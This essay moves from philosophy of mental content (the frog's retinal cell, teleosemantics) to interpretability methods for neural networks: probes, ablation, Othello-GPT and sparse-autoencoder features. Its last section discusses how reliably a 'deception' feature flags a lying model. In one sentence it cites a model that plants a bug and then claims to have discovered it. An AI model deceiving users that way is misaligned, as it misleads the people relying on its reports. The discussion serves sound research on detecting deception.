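Two species could have the same retinal cell, responding to the same objects at the same rate. In the first species, the cell could feed a circuit for catching insects, as it does in the frog. The second species could eat plants and live among insects that carry a deadly parasite, and its cell could feed a circuit that makes the animal leap away.

A researcher who recorded only from the cell could not tell the species apart, and a decoder trained on one would work perfectly on the other. But if the researcher called it a "prey detector", the label would seem wrong for an animal that has no prey. The theories give different answers:

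| Theory | Content in the animal that catches | Content in the animal that flees |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Food, or a small dark moving thing | A dangerous insect, or a small dark moving thing |
| Millikan | Food | Danger |
| Neander | A small dark moving thing | A small dark moving thing |
| Shea | A nutritious flying object | A dangerous flying object |

Dretske's theory doesn't settle the answer because each function can still be described in two ways. In one version, summarized in an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a representation is a state recruited both to indicate something and to cause a movement. The movement differs between the species, but the state could still indicate the same thing in each.

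David Papineau would agree with Millikan. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), he says that the behaviour of the monkeys who respond to a call determines what would make it true. If one group climbed trees on hearing a call and another came to eat, the calls would have different contents even if they sounded identical.

Suppose an insect without the parasite flies past the second animal, and the cell fires. On Millikan's theory this is a false alarm, but on Neander's the cell has signalled correctly. On Neander's theory, a researcher can find out what the cell represents mostly by showing the animal different objects, provided evolution favoured the responses. On Millikan's or Shea's, the researcher also has to trace where the signal goes and find out what the resulting behaviour achieves.

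A natural compromise is to say that the retinal cell means "small dark moving thing" in both species, and that a later state means "food" in one and "danger" in the other. This works well if the same cell supplies several circuits, whereas Millikan's theory would seem to give a single burst of firing two contents at once in an animal that used the cell both for catching and for fleeing. But the same question then arises about the later state. Neander argues that even the toad's T5-2 cells, which are in the optic tectum and engage the prey-catching mechanism, represent a moving, wormlike stimulus at a certain place, not food.

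### Knowing the task may not be enough

Everyone in this debate agrees that the frog catches food by detecting small dark moving things, which are mostly flies, but they disagree about what the signal means. Knowing the task is therefore not always enough to determine a signal's content.

One reason is that evolution favours a whole chain of effects. Neander illustrates this with antelopes in which a change to haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood, has spread. The change increased their oxygen uptake, which let them move to higher ground, where they found better grass and became healthier. All these effects helped the change to spread, so any of them could count as its function. Similarly, the frog's cell detected small dark things, which helped the frog to catch them, which fed it.

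Philosophers have proposed other readings of the frog's signal. Nicholas Agar combines the candidates into "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez argues for something like "fly", because flies are the natural kind that explains why smallness, darkness, movement and nutrition often occur together. Bergman accepts that the signal has no single precise content, and compares this to ordinary vagueness. He thinks there are good reasons not to expect the same imprecision in human beliefs and desires.

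This seems the most sensible view of the frog, because the frog does the same thing whether the signal means "fly" or "food", and it may have no other states that would distinguish the two. A person can believe that something is a fly without believing that it is edible, and will act differently as a result. Reverse inference about people can therefore draw on more behaviour, although this may not always narrow the possibilities to one.

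### Does the past matter?

On the theories of Dretske, Millikan and Neander, what a signal means depends on its history. That history can seem irrelevant to what the brain is doing now. Donald Davidson's example is Swampman, an exact physical copy of Davidson that comes into existence by chance. We can imagine a frog copied by chance in the same way. Its cells would fire at flies, and it would snap at them and feed itself. No physiologist could find any difference between it and an ordinary frog. But it has no ancestors, so on these theories its parts have no functions and its firing cells represent nothing.

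Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions about imaginary creatures are a poor guide to what representation is. People might once have called any clear, drinkable liquid "water", and it took chemistry to show that water is H₂O. Biologists also need to classify some things by their history. If kidneys were defined only by what they can do now, the failed kidneys of people on dialysis would not count as kidneys.

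Shea's theory makes the result less strange. The swamp frog has no task functions at first, but it acquires them once it learns something or its behaviour helps keep it alive. Other philosophers make functions depend much less on history. Bence Nanay defines a trait's function as what would contribute to the animal's fitness, and Gualtiero Piccinini bases functions on regular contributions to goals such as survival and reproduction.

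The dispute matters less in a laboratory than in philosophy, because researchers seldom have direct evidence of how evolution shaped a particular cell. They usually infer it from what the cell does for the animal now, which is the same evidence that Nanay or Piccinini would use. But what a cell evolved to do and what it does now can differ when the environment has changed. If a pond fills with floating plastic beads, the frog's cell may fire mostly at beads, and those who rely on history can still say that it is misfiring.

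### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan raises a more basic objection, that no fact makes one of the cell's correlates *the* content. She agrees that the cell correlates with flies, with nutritious objects and with small dark moving things, and that these correlations are objective facts. Shea prefers nutritious flying objects as the content because they explain the frog's success more directly. To Egan, that explanation is more direct only because we have already described the task as getting nutrients. She thinks the preference reflects the theorist's desire for a simple explanation, not a difference in the frog.

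On her view, the content is a gloss that the theorist adds for convenience. "This cell represents a wormlike stimulus" summarises what activates the toad's T5-2 cells. The cells and their role in catching prey are real, but a scientist could say everything important about them in terms of causes and effects, without mentioning representation. John Krakauer has raised a related objection, that we shouldn't posit representations when they don't seem necessary to explain behaviour. Shea (2022) replies to him.

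Shea assumes that explanatory relations are objective in the study of content, as in any other science. He also thinks that anyone who accepts all the facts on which he bases content can dispute only the word "representation". Egan answers that the disagreement isn't merely verbal, because she thinks those facts explain the behaviour by themselves. In *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist* (2015), Neander doubts that a view like Egan's is a stable alternative. She argues that, when challenged, it risks turning into one of its rivals, such as the view that mental content doesn't exist or the view that natural facts determine it.

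Shea reasonably argues that the task isn't simply the theorist's choice. A frog that caught only pellets would starve, while one that caught food of some other shape would not, so getting food is especially important in explaining why frogs snap. But frogs got food by catching small dark things, and evolution favoured that too. Egan's argument is therefore strongest where the function itself has several good descriptions. It gives much less reason to doubt that some readings are wrong. "The cell signals cold water" is false on every theory here, whatever the theorist's purposes.

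### Codes and experiments

Neuroscientists often avoid the question of what a signal is about by saying that a cell "codes for" something. Romain Brette criticized this habit in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019). When researchers say that a neuron's firing rate encodes a property, he argues, they usually mean that the two correlate in an experiment that holds other things constant, but the brain cannot rely on those things being constant.

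The response of the frog's cell, for example, depends on an object's size, the curve of its edge, and whether it moves smoothly or in jerks. An experimenter who varies only the size could find what looks like a code for size. But in the pond, the same firing rate could come from an object of an effective size moving smoothly or one of a less effective size moving in jerks, and the rate alone would not show which.

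Brette also points out that a code is useful only to someone who knows what its symbols stand for. The observer in Lettvin's weather example can work out the man's code because he can see the clouds. The researcher can compare the cell's firing with the object on the screen, but the frog's brain has no separate view of the object. And Brette objects that researchers treat a neuron's pulses as quantities to read off at the end of a trial, when in the brain they are events that affect other cells at particular moments.

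These are good reasons not to move from "the firing correlates with X" to "the brain reads the firing as X". They do not show that neurons represent nothing. Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, had already argued that experimenters can test whether a neural signal is a representation, and that they routinely observe and manipulate such signals. For a sensory signal, they require evidence of three things:

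- The signal carries information about something outside the system.
- A range of similar signals corresponds systematically to a range of similar external states.
- The system uses the signals to guide behaviour.

A motor signal is about a future external state that it has to help bring about. For example, a command to pick up an orange succeeds if the animal picks up the orange.

Lettvin's recordings provide much of the evidence that the frog's cells meet the first two requirements. The cells respond selectively to small dark objects, and their fibres end in the tectum in an orderly map of the retina, so activity at different points corresponds to objects in different places. The recordings do not test the third requirement, because the frogs were lying still. An experimenter could test it by stimulating fibres at one point in the map to see whether the frog snaps at the corresponding place,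 or by silencing them to see whether it misses real flies there. Stimulating the cell would also distinguish the two imaginary species, because one would snap and the other would leap away.

This answers much of Brette's concern, because it tests what the signal does inside the animal as well as what it correlates with. However, Thomson and Piccinini also include function in their definition. They say a sensory signal represents a fact if the system has the function of producing the signal so that it carries information about that fact and can guide behaviour with respect to it. When a frog snaps at a fly, it is also snapping at food and at a small dark moving thing. If the experimenter offers a pellet instead, the frog will probably snap at that too, and the experiment alone will not show whether the frog has made a mistake.

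## Reading a trained network without knowing its task

Theories that base content on function depend on history, and the history of an artificial network is much better documented than that of the frog's cell, which nobody recorded. The network's developers chose the training data and the score that training had to improve, and they can run the training again. A language model, for example, learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word). Knowing this training task still leaves open most of what someone interpreting the network's activations needs to know.

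### Three meanings of "the task"

When researchers talk about a network's task, they may mean any of these:

- The *training objective* is the score that training improves, such as the probability that a language model gives to the word that actually comes next.
- The *demand of the input* is what a particular input requires. After "The capital of France is", the model has to produce the name of a city.
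- The *sub-problem* of a component is the work that one part of the network does towards the output, such as carrying the information that the country is France to the point where the model predicts the next word.

The instructions given to a person in a scanner set something like the demand of the input. A region's function in a context, in Klein's sense, is close to a sub-problem.

A language model's training objective, predicting the next word, doesn't determine which task a particular input requires, because almost anything can come next in a text. The model has to translate if the text is a translation and add if it is a sum. An activation that tracks the number 7 could reflect a quantity to add in one input and a chapter number to copy in another. Many language models are also trained further, on human ratings or on solving problems, so next-word prediction may not be their whole objective.

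Knowing what an input demands also doesn't tell us how a network meets that demand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on how networks work inside, describes a small network that learned modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. A person might add and carry, but the network used a Fourier transform, a method based on waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. Someone who knew both the objective and the demand but looked for a unit that carries the one would not have found it. The same review mentions image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, so a unit that is active for photographs of fish could be detecting fingers.

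Researchers' choice of inputs also affects what a component seems to mean. A *direction* in a network's activations is a fixed weighting of a layer's units, which gives each input a single value. In one study that Sharkey and colleagues cite, people tried to interpret directions in the language model BERT by looking at the inputs with the highest values. They gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of text the inputs came from.

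### What a probe's accuracy shows

Probes read information from a network's activations much as decoders read it from brain activity, and researchers train and test them in the same way. To make a probe for parts of speech, they run labelled sentences through the network without changing it, record a layer's activations for each word, and train a small model to predict the word's part of speech from them. Some probes are linear, like most decoders, and use a weighted sum of the activations. Others add a hidden layer of units, which lets them learn more complicated rules. As with a decoder, high accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the information, and the probe may have learned much of the task itself.

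In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much a probe can do by itself. They studied the language model ELMo and 45 parts of speech. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying the word and memorizing its label.

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Gap |
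|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on real parts of speech, but the large one learns random labels almost as well. When Hewitt and Liang instead had probes predict which word each word depends on grammatically, one with a large hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). They call the gap between real and random accuracy "selectivity". It differs from a brain region's selectivity for a process but serves a similar purpose, because it indicates how well a probe would do if there were no grammar to find.

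Comparing layers by this gap instead of by accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but the gap was larger on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). Probes on the first layer may be slightly more accurate only because that layer makes individual words easier to identify.

Later researchers criticized the control's design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one label in the control, so the control rewards pure memorization and looks little like natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. That change should have had no effect if the control measured only the probe's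 power. The gap therefore depends on the network as well as the probe, as the comparison of ELMo's layers had already suggested.

Researchers still use controls of this kind, but now adapt them to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states of two language models will lead to success. Success is more common at some positions than at others, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. For one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but made the individual labels meaningless. All 50 main probes beat this control, so they had picked up something besides position. The average margin was 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

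*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, goes further and takes a large gap as a sign that the network "genuinely encodes" the property. Even if the network does encode the property, it may not use it.

### Properties that the task doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on a task for which a property of the input was useless. Each network read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One version used only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help the network decide. The researchers then trained a probe to tell past from present tense in new sentences, where guessing would be right half the time.

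In one type of network, the probe decoded tense with 82.8% accuracy when the network had been trained on past-tense sentence pairs, and 82.9% when it had been trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. The results were similar for whether the subject was singular or plural (78.8% and 79.5%). So being able to decode tense from such a network gives a researcher no reason to conclude that the network used tense to compare sentences.

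Much of the information about tense came from an earlier stage of training. The networks began with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers for each word that another system had learned from other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random numbers instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% in networks trained on all the pairs. A researcher who considered only the sentence comparison task would have overlooked the earlier training objective that supplied most of the tense information.

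Some of it remained even without this head start. The researchers then built an artificial task that only required a network to compare the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter "c" later in a random half of the strings. The letter was irrelevant to the correct answer, but a probe could detect it from the network's activations with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

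These were small networks of a type that is less common now, so the percentages may not carry over to large language models. But a larger network has even more capacity for information that its task doesn't require. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a probe's failure can therefore be more meaningful than its success.

### Removing a property

A more direct test is to remove a property from the activations and see whether the network's output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with BERT, which is trained to fill in hidden words. The researchers trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this with new probes until none could beat guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

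These are their results for words that BERT could see. Before any deletion, it reproduced about 94% of these words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech, detailed | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
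| Parts of speech, broad | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries quite well, but deleting this information did not harm BERT's performance. Parts of speech are the clearest case of information that BERT used, because deleting them did far more damage than deleting random directions. The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker. Deleting them did a lot of damage, but it meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 directions, which leaves very little, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage.

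The results also depended on whether the word was hidden or visible in the input, although the training objective was the same in both cases. When the researchers hid the word, BERT had to work it out from the context and was right about 58% of the time. Deleting the ends of phrases then lowered its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for random deletion. The effect is small, but it suggests that BERT used phrase boundaries to some extent to guess a hidden word and not at all to reproduce a visible one.

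Later work has made these experiments harder to interpret. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares the older method, repeated deletion, with two more precise ones. In two of three cases, random deletion did more damage than the older method, a result that would normally count as no evidence that the model uses the property. Random deletion did not do more damage than the newer methods.

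Many studies delete only the direction that a probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this may not remove the information. Suppose a network stores the same value y in two places, so that its state is (y, y), and the probe reads the first. Deleting that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y from the second place. If the rest of the network reads the first place, performance collapses, and if it reads the second, performance doesn't change. In both cases y is still there, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network depends on y.

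Jiang found this pattern in networks trained on simple tasks, such as tracking how many brackets are open. When Jiang deleted one direction, the networks lost about a third of their accuracy on the bracket task, though a new probe could read the number of open brackets as well as before. In other cases, the deletion had almost no effect and the information seemed unused. But when Jiang kept deleting directions until no linear probe worked, two larger pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with less than 3% for random deletions of the same size.

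This is good evidence that the models relied on something in the deleted directions. However, Jiang used the older deletion method, which may also have removed some related information, and a linear method can't remove information that a network stores in a nonlinear form.

### Othello-GPT

A probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. To make a legal move, you must trap a line of your opponent's discs between the new disc and another of your own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves from 20 million games, without giving it the rules or a board. After training, only about one in 10,000 of its top predictions was illegal.

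The players in these games chose legal moves at random, so training did not reward the network for learning to win. It was trained to predict the next move, and the best it could do was to divide its predictions among the legal moves. It therefore had to identify the legal moves for each input, and solving the sub-problem of keeping track of the discs on the board helps with this.

Li's group trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Even on the best layer, linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. These results suggested that the trained network encoded the board in a nonlinear form.

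Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg then labeled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. With these labels, linear probes correctly classified more than 99% of squares in the later layers.

Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's.

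| Whose turn | Owner of the disc | m | t | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | +1 | +1 | Black |
| Black | Opponent | −1 | +1 | White |
| White | Player to move | +1 | −1 | White |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | Black |

A disc is black when m × t is +1. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of m and t, so it can't multiply them. Both m and t average zero across the two black rows, and also across the two white rows. Any weighted sum therefore gives black and white discs the same average score and can't separate them. A hidden layer can calculate the product, which is why the more powerful probes worked.

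This also explains roughly how often the linear probes failed. On average about half the squares are empty, so a probe that identified empty squares and assigned colours to the rest at random would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

The better labels follow from the rules of the game. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is and which belong to the opponent, so swapping all the colours and the turn would leave the legal moves the same. The network has to predict moves for both sides, and it can use one procedure for both if it labels discs "mine" and "the opponent's" rather than black and white, as a spectator would.

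Li's group knew the rules of Othello and still chose the labels a spectator would use. The example shows that knowing the objective and the rules may not be enough to choose the right labels if the interpreter hasn't worked out what the network needs to compute at each move.

An intervention would not have corrected the labels either. Li's group used the probes with a hidden layer to alter the activations as if one disc had changed colour. The network's predictions then mostly matched the legal moves on the altered board, with about 0.1 errors per position compared with 2.7 without the alteration. This worked even for boards that could never occur in a legal game, which is strong evidence that the network uses its record of the board. But on any given turn, changing a disc from black to white also changes its owner, so the result supports "black" and "white" as much as "mine" and "the opponent's".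 The second pair of labels is better because it stays simple from one turn to the next.

### Chess concepts without names

Researchers in the Othello studies could work out the correct label for every square from the rules. Lisa Schut and colleagues had no such labels when they looked for new ideas in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself (PNAS, 2025).

Researchers compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior alternatives, and searched for directions in its activations that distinguished the two. They kept a direction only if another network could learn to choose better moves from examples of the concept it represented, and if that concept was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

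The researchers then gave chess puzzles based on these concepts to four top grandmasters. The players tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles with the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. Sharkey and colleagues cite this project as a promising example of using interpretability to do something that would be hard or impossible without it.

It also shows where an interpreter needs to know the game. Someone who had never played chess could carry out the whole search, but would end up with lists of numbers and a collection of positions. Only a strong player could tell what the positions have in common, and whether the idea is new or a familiar one in another form.

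Four players are too few to show how well the method works, and some of the improvement could have come from practice with that type of puzzle. Even a clear improvement would leave some doubt about what the direction represents, because a grandmaster could learn to choose the same moves as AlphaZero for reasons that have little to do with what the direction does inside the network.

### Knowing that a component matters and knowing what it does

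Ablation deletes part of a network's activity. Another common intervention, activation patching, replaces an activation with one from a different input. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Researchers run it again on "The capital of Italy is" and record its activations. They then repeat the first run, replacing one activation with its value from the second. If the answer changes to "Rome", that activation helps determine which capital the model names.

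The choice of the second input matters as much as the choice of control condition in a brain scan. Both sentences ask for a city, so comparing them cannot reveal the components that make the answer a city rather than, say, a river.

A network can also compensate for an ablation. Hu and colleagues describe research on attention heads, the components of a language model that move information from one word to another. When researchers removed some heads, later components made up for part of the loss, by an amount that varied with the input. Suppose a head normally adds 3 to the score of the correct answer, and other heads add an extra 2 when it is gone. Removing the head lowers the score by only 1, so the head looks much less important than it is. Some components lower the correct answer's score, and a search for parts that improve performance will miss them.

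An intervention can have a large effect for the wrong reason. Jiang summarizes work by Makelov and colleagues in which changing some activations altered the output as if a feature had changed, but did so through a pathway that is normally dormant. A simple invented case shows how. Suppose that a is +1 for France and −1 for Italy but no later component reads it, while b is always 0 but would affect the answer if it changed. The state is (1, 0) for France and (−1, 0) for Italy. A researcher who patches along the direction that weights a and b equally changes the French state to (0, −1). The answer may now change because b has changed, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the model normally uses this direction to tell the countries apart. (Other researchers dispute how far Makelov's results show a real illusion, as Sharkey and colleagues note.)

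Even a genuine effect may not show what a component does. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue that research on networks often treats a causal result as an explanation, a complaint Krakauer and colleagues made about neuroscience. They cite research that traced a language model's factual knowledge to certain layers. If those layers stored the facts, editing the facts should have worked best there, but later work found that the tracing did not predict where editing would work best. The researchers may therefore have been wrong about the layers' role, even though the layers did have an effect.

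Hu and colleagues propose a set of principles for avoiding such mistakes, with one general principle about measurement and five about what to infer:

- **Measurement (0).** Ask how far a result depends on the method. The results of activation patching can change with the second input and with how researchers score the output.
- **Object (1).** Treat the choice of a single unit, a group of units or a whole circuit as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can decode information about a task even after they leave out every neuron that responds selectively to it.
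- **Use (2).** Distinguish information that is present from information that later stages use.
- **Role (3).** Distinguish a component that matters from one with a known role, which is the lesson that they draw from the finches.
- **Organization (4).** Once several components have roles, find out how they depend on one another.
- **Invariance (5).** Look for what stays the same in other conditions, and reconsider the object if necessary. In some language models, the procedure for a task remains fairly stable as training continues, while the components that carry it out change.

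A study can start anywhere on this list and return to earlier points as evidence comes in. The Othello-GPT experiments gave good evidence that the network uses its record of the board, because changing that record changed the predictions. They gave less evidence about role and organization, such as which components detect that a move has trapped a line of discs.

Researchers following the principles might still have missed the mistake with black and white. Li's group had found information about the board and shown that the network used it, so the results seemed to satisfy the principle about use. Hu and colleagues come closest to the needed advice when they tell researchers to specify precisely what they want to explain. It would help to state separately what the training objective is, what the input requires and what sub-problem the component is supposed to solve.

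### What full access adds

Researchers can record every activation in a network exactly, repeat an input as often as they like, and change one number and then undo the change. Sharkey and colleagues say this level of access and control is not possible in biological systems. Having it removes several problems of brain research, such as voxels that mix signals from thousands of cells and animals that get tired or change their minds.

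Researchers can also train a second network with a different training history, which may be more useful than exact measurement. This lets them test whether a signal would be there if the task had not required it, something they can usually only guess about a brain. Nobody could raise a child who heard only past-tense sentences to find out whether tense could still be decoded from the child's brain, but Ravichander and colleagues were able to do almost exactly that with networks.

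Full access doesn't make a network easy to understand, however, as the study of the microprocessor had already shown. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed from each other, argues that the obstacles are the same in both fields. A complete account of a circuit may require silencing components in combination, because some compensate for others. Ten components have 1,024 combinations, and 100 have more than 10³⁰. In the worst case, the number of experiments needed grows exponentially with the number of components, and being able to repeat each experiment exactly doesn't reduce it.

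The essay also warns that interventions can link a function to the wrong part of a network, and that simplified descriptions of a network's activity can fit the original data but fail on new data. Sharkey and colleagues report a related weakness in circuits, the sets of connected components that researchers identify as responsible for a task. A circuit may match the network's average performance on the task but poorly predict its behavior on individual inputs. They suggest this is partly because people define the tasks, and the network may not divide its work the same way.

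The argument about combinations concerns the worst case, and a real network may be much easier to study because training often produces regularities that researchers can exploit. Othello-GPT had many millions of possible positions, but a simple rule about which player owned each disc worked for nearly all of them. The tasks explained so far are not a fair sample, though. Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers chose many of them because they were simple to define and study, and that attempts on arbitrary tasks have gone less well. In Othello, a short program can calculate the correct label for every square after every move. Researchers can record activations just as exactly in a model that answers medical questions or gives advice about a quarrel, but they have no such program to calculate the labels.

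## Naming mental states inside language models

Researchers also name parts of a language model's activity after mental states such as deception and fear, which are much harder to check than the discs on an Othello board. The names are often good descriptions of the text the model is processing, but readers may mistake them for descriptions of the model itself.

### How a feature gets its name

Many named features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate model that researchers train on a language model's activations. It learns a large set of directions and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of them:

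activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a feature's direction, and each f is that feature's strength in the activation. Training penalizes the autoencoder for reconstruction error and for using many features at once, so almost every f is zero for any one input. A feature "fires" when its f is above some threshold.

The features have no names at this stage. To name one, researchers usually collect the passages where it is strongest, and a person or another language model writes down what the passages have in common. If most of them are about people lying, the researchers name the feature "deception". Vilas and colleagues point out that even researchers who set out to study a network without a prior theory rely heavily on human interpretation. Automatic methods also depend on assumptions, for example about whether to look at units or directions.

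Researchers can also start from a concept and find a direction for it by contrasting prompts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic recorded a model's activations just before it answered the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activations for 100 other concepts. Brain imaging uses the same subtraction method, and the result depends just as much on the choice of comparison.

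Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 when the model is deceiving a user, and the second is 1 when it is playing a role. A researcher contrasts deceptive replies given in role-play, (1, 1), with honest replies given outside it, (0, 0). The difference is the direction (1, 1), which weights both properties equally. A lie told outside role-play, (1, 0), then gets the same score along this direction as an honest answer given in role-play, (0, 1).

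Naming a feature is a forward inference. For example, researchers find that texts about lying make a feature fire, so they name it after lying. Someone who sees that feature fire in a new conversation and concludes that the model is lying is making the reverse inference.

### How much one firing shows

A hypothetical "deception" feature fires in 90% of deceptive replies and 5% of honest ones. Its Bayes factor is 18, which is strong evidence on Jeffreys's scale. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, then 100 of every 100,000 replies are deceptive, and the feature fires in 90 of them. It also fires in 4,995 of the 99,900 honest replies. Only 90 of the 5,085 firings, or about 1.8%, come from deceptive replies.

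Now suppose the users are writing fiction. Many of the characters in their stories lie, so the feature fires in 60% of honest replies, and the Bayes factor falls to 1.5. The table shows the probability that a reply is deceptive, given that the feature fired.

| Share of replies that are deceptive | Feature fires in 5% of honest replies | Feature fires in 60% of honest replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.15% |
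| 1 in 10 | 67% | 14% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 60% |

If a researcher tests the feature on equal numbers of deceptive and honest replies, none of them fiction, 95% of its firings will be correct, but only about 2% will be correct when deception is rare.

False alarms are even more likely if the researcher checks whether the feature fires anywhere in a reply. If the feature has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each token, then 87% of honest 200-token replies will contain at least one.

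To replace the invented 90% and 5% with real figures, researchers need replies they can identify as deceptive without using the feature. False replies aren't enough, because the model may be mistaken. Replies from a model that was told to lie are easy to collect, but a feature that identifies them may be responding to the instruction. The clearest cases include a record of both what the model did and what it then told the user, as when it plants a bug in a program and claims to have discovered it.

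The fiction example also shows that a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone. To summarize a spy novel, a model has to keep track of who is lying to whom, so a deception feature that fires during the task is working properly. Someone who concludes from that activity that the model itself is being deceptive has misinterpreted the feature.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using a standard analysis of the time, they found voxels whose signal appeared to predict the emotional situations. They had run many tests without correcting for the number of tests. Someone who tests 10,000 voxels, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false positive, should expect about ten to appear active by chance.

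*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar demonstration with BERT. The researchers gave the network random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from the film website IMDb through it. Some summaries of its activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple tests, and they don't expect these correlations to remain significant after correction.

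A simple probe trained on the random network also predicted sentiment with some success on sentences it had not seen. A correction for multiple tests would not remove this result. The probe probably succeeds because "wonderful" and "terrible" produce different numbers even in a random network, and it can learn which numbers go with praise. The name "sentiment" would then correctly describe the sentences but not the network, which does not use the information.

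The same paper cites Heap and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders also produce apparently interpretable features from random language models. A feature with a clear theme is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since the method can find one even in a model that has learned nothing. The features of trained models may still be real, but researchers would have to show that a trained model has features that a random one lacks, such as more abstract ones.

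Names can also depend on the particular autoencoder. Hu and colleagues note that a model's activity has no unique decomposition into features. When researchers train several autoencoders independently, individual features may differ from one to the next, although the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. A subspace is like a flat sheet of paper on which each autoencoder draws its own axes. One might have an axis for lying and another for secrecy, while a second autoencoder splits the same sheet into betrayal and pretence. Claims about the sheet may hold up better than claims about any one axis. (The BERT directions whose meaning changed with the collection of text, which researchers reported in 2021, were an early warning of the same kind.)

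*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating every analysis on a network that cannot have the mechanism in question, such as one with the same structure and random weights. This can take little computation, because 20 random versions are enough to allow a p-value as low as 1/21, or just under 0.05. The researchers report that such a test removes some false discoveries from probing and makes the remaining effects much smaller.

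Passing the test shows that training made a difference. It does not show that the name is right, because several names may fit the same evidence. The paper gives this problem a mathematical form. Let e be a proposed explanation and q a question about the network, such as what it would do if one activation were different. The error of the explanation is

L(e) = average over the questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e predicts)

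where D measures how far apart the two answers are. If only one explanation has the lowest error, the evidence identifies it. If several are tied, the researcher should report all of them.

Suppose the questions are only about lies to users and honest small talk. The labels "this feature fires when the model deceives" and "this feature fires when there is deception in the text" will then predict the same answers. Adding questions about spy novels separates them. Other labels are harder to separate because a network may contain several pathways that could each produce the behaviour, in which case researchers need more targeted interventions.

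The paper accepts that a network may run one particular algorithm, whatever the researcher asks, but argues that a researcher who wants to find that algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out. It exempts exploratory work from this requirement, because such work only has to suggest hypotheses. Many feature names would be unobjectionable if people treated them as hypotheses.

### The words a model is ready to say

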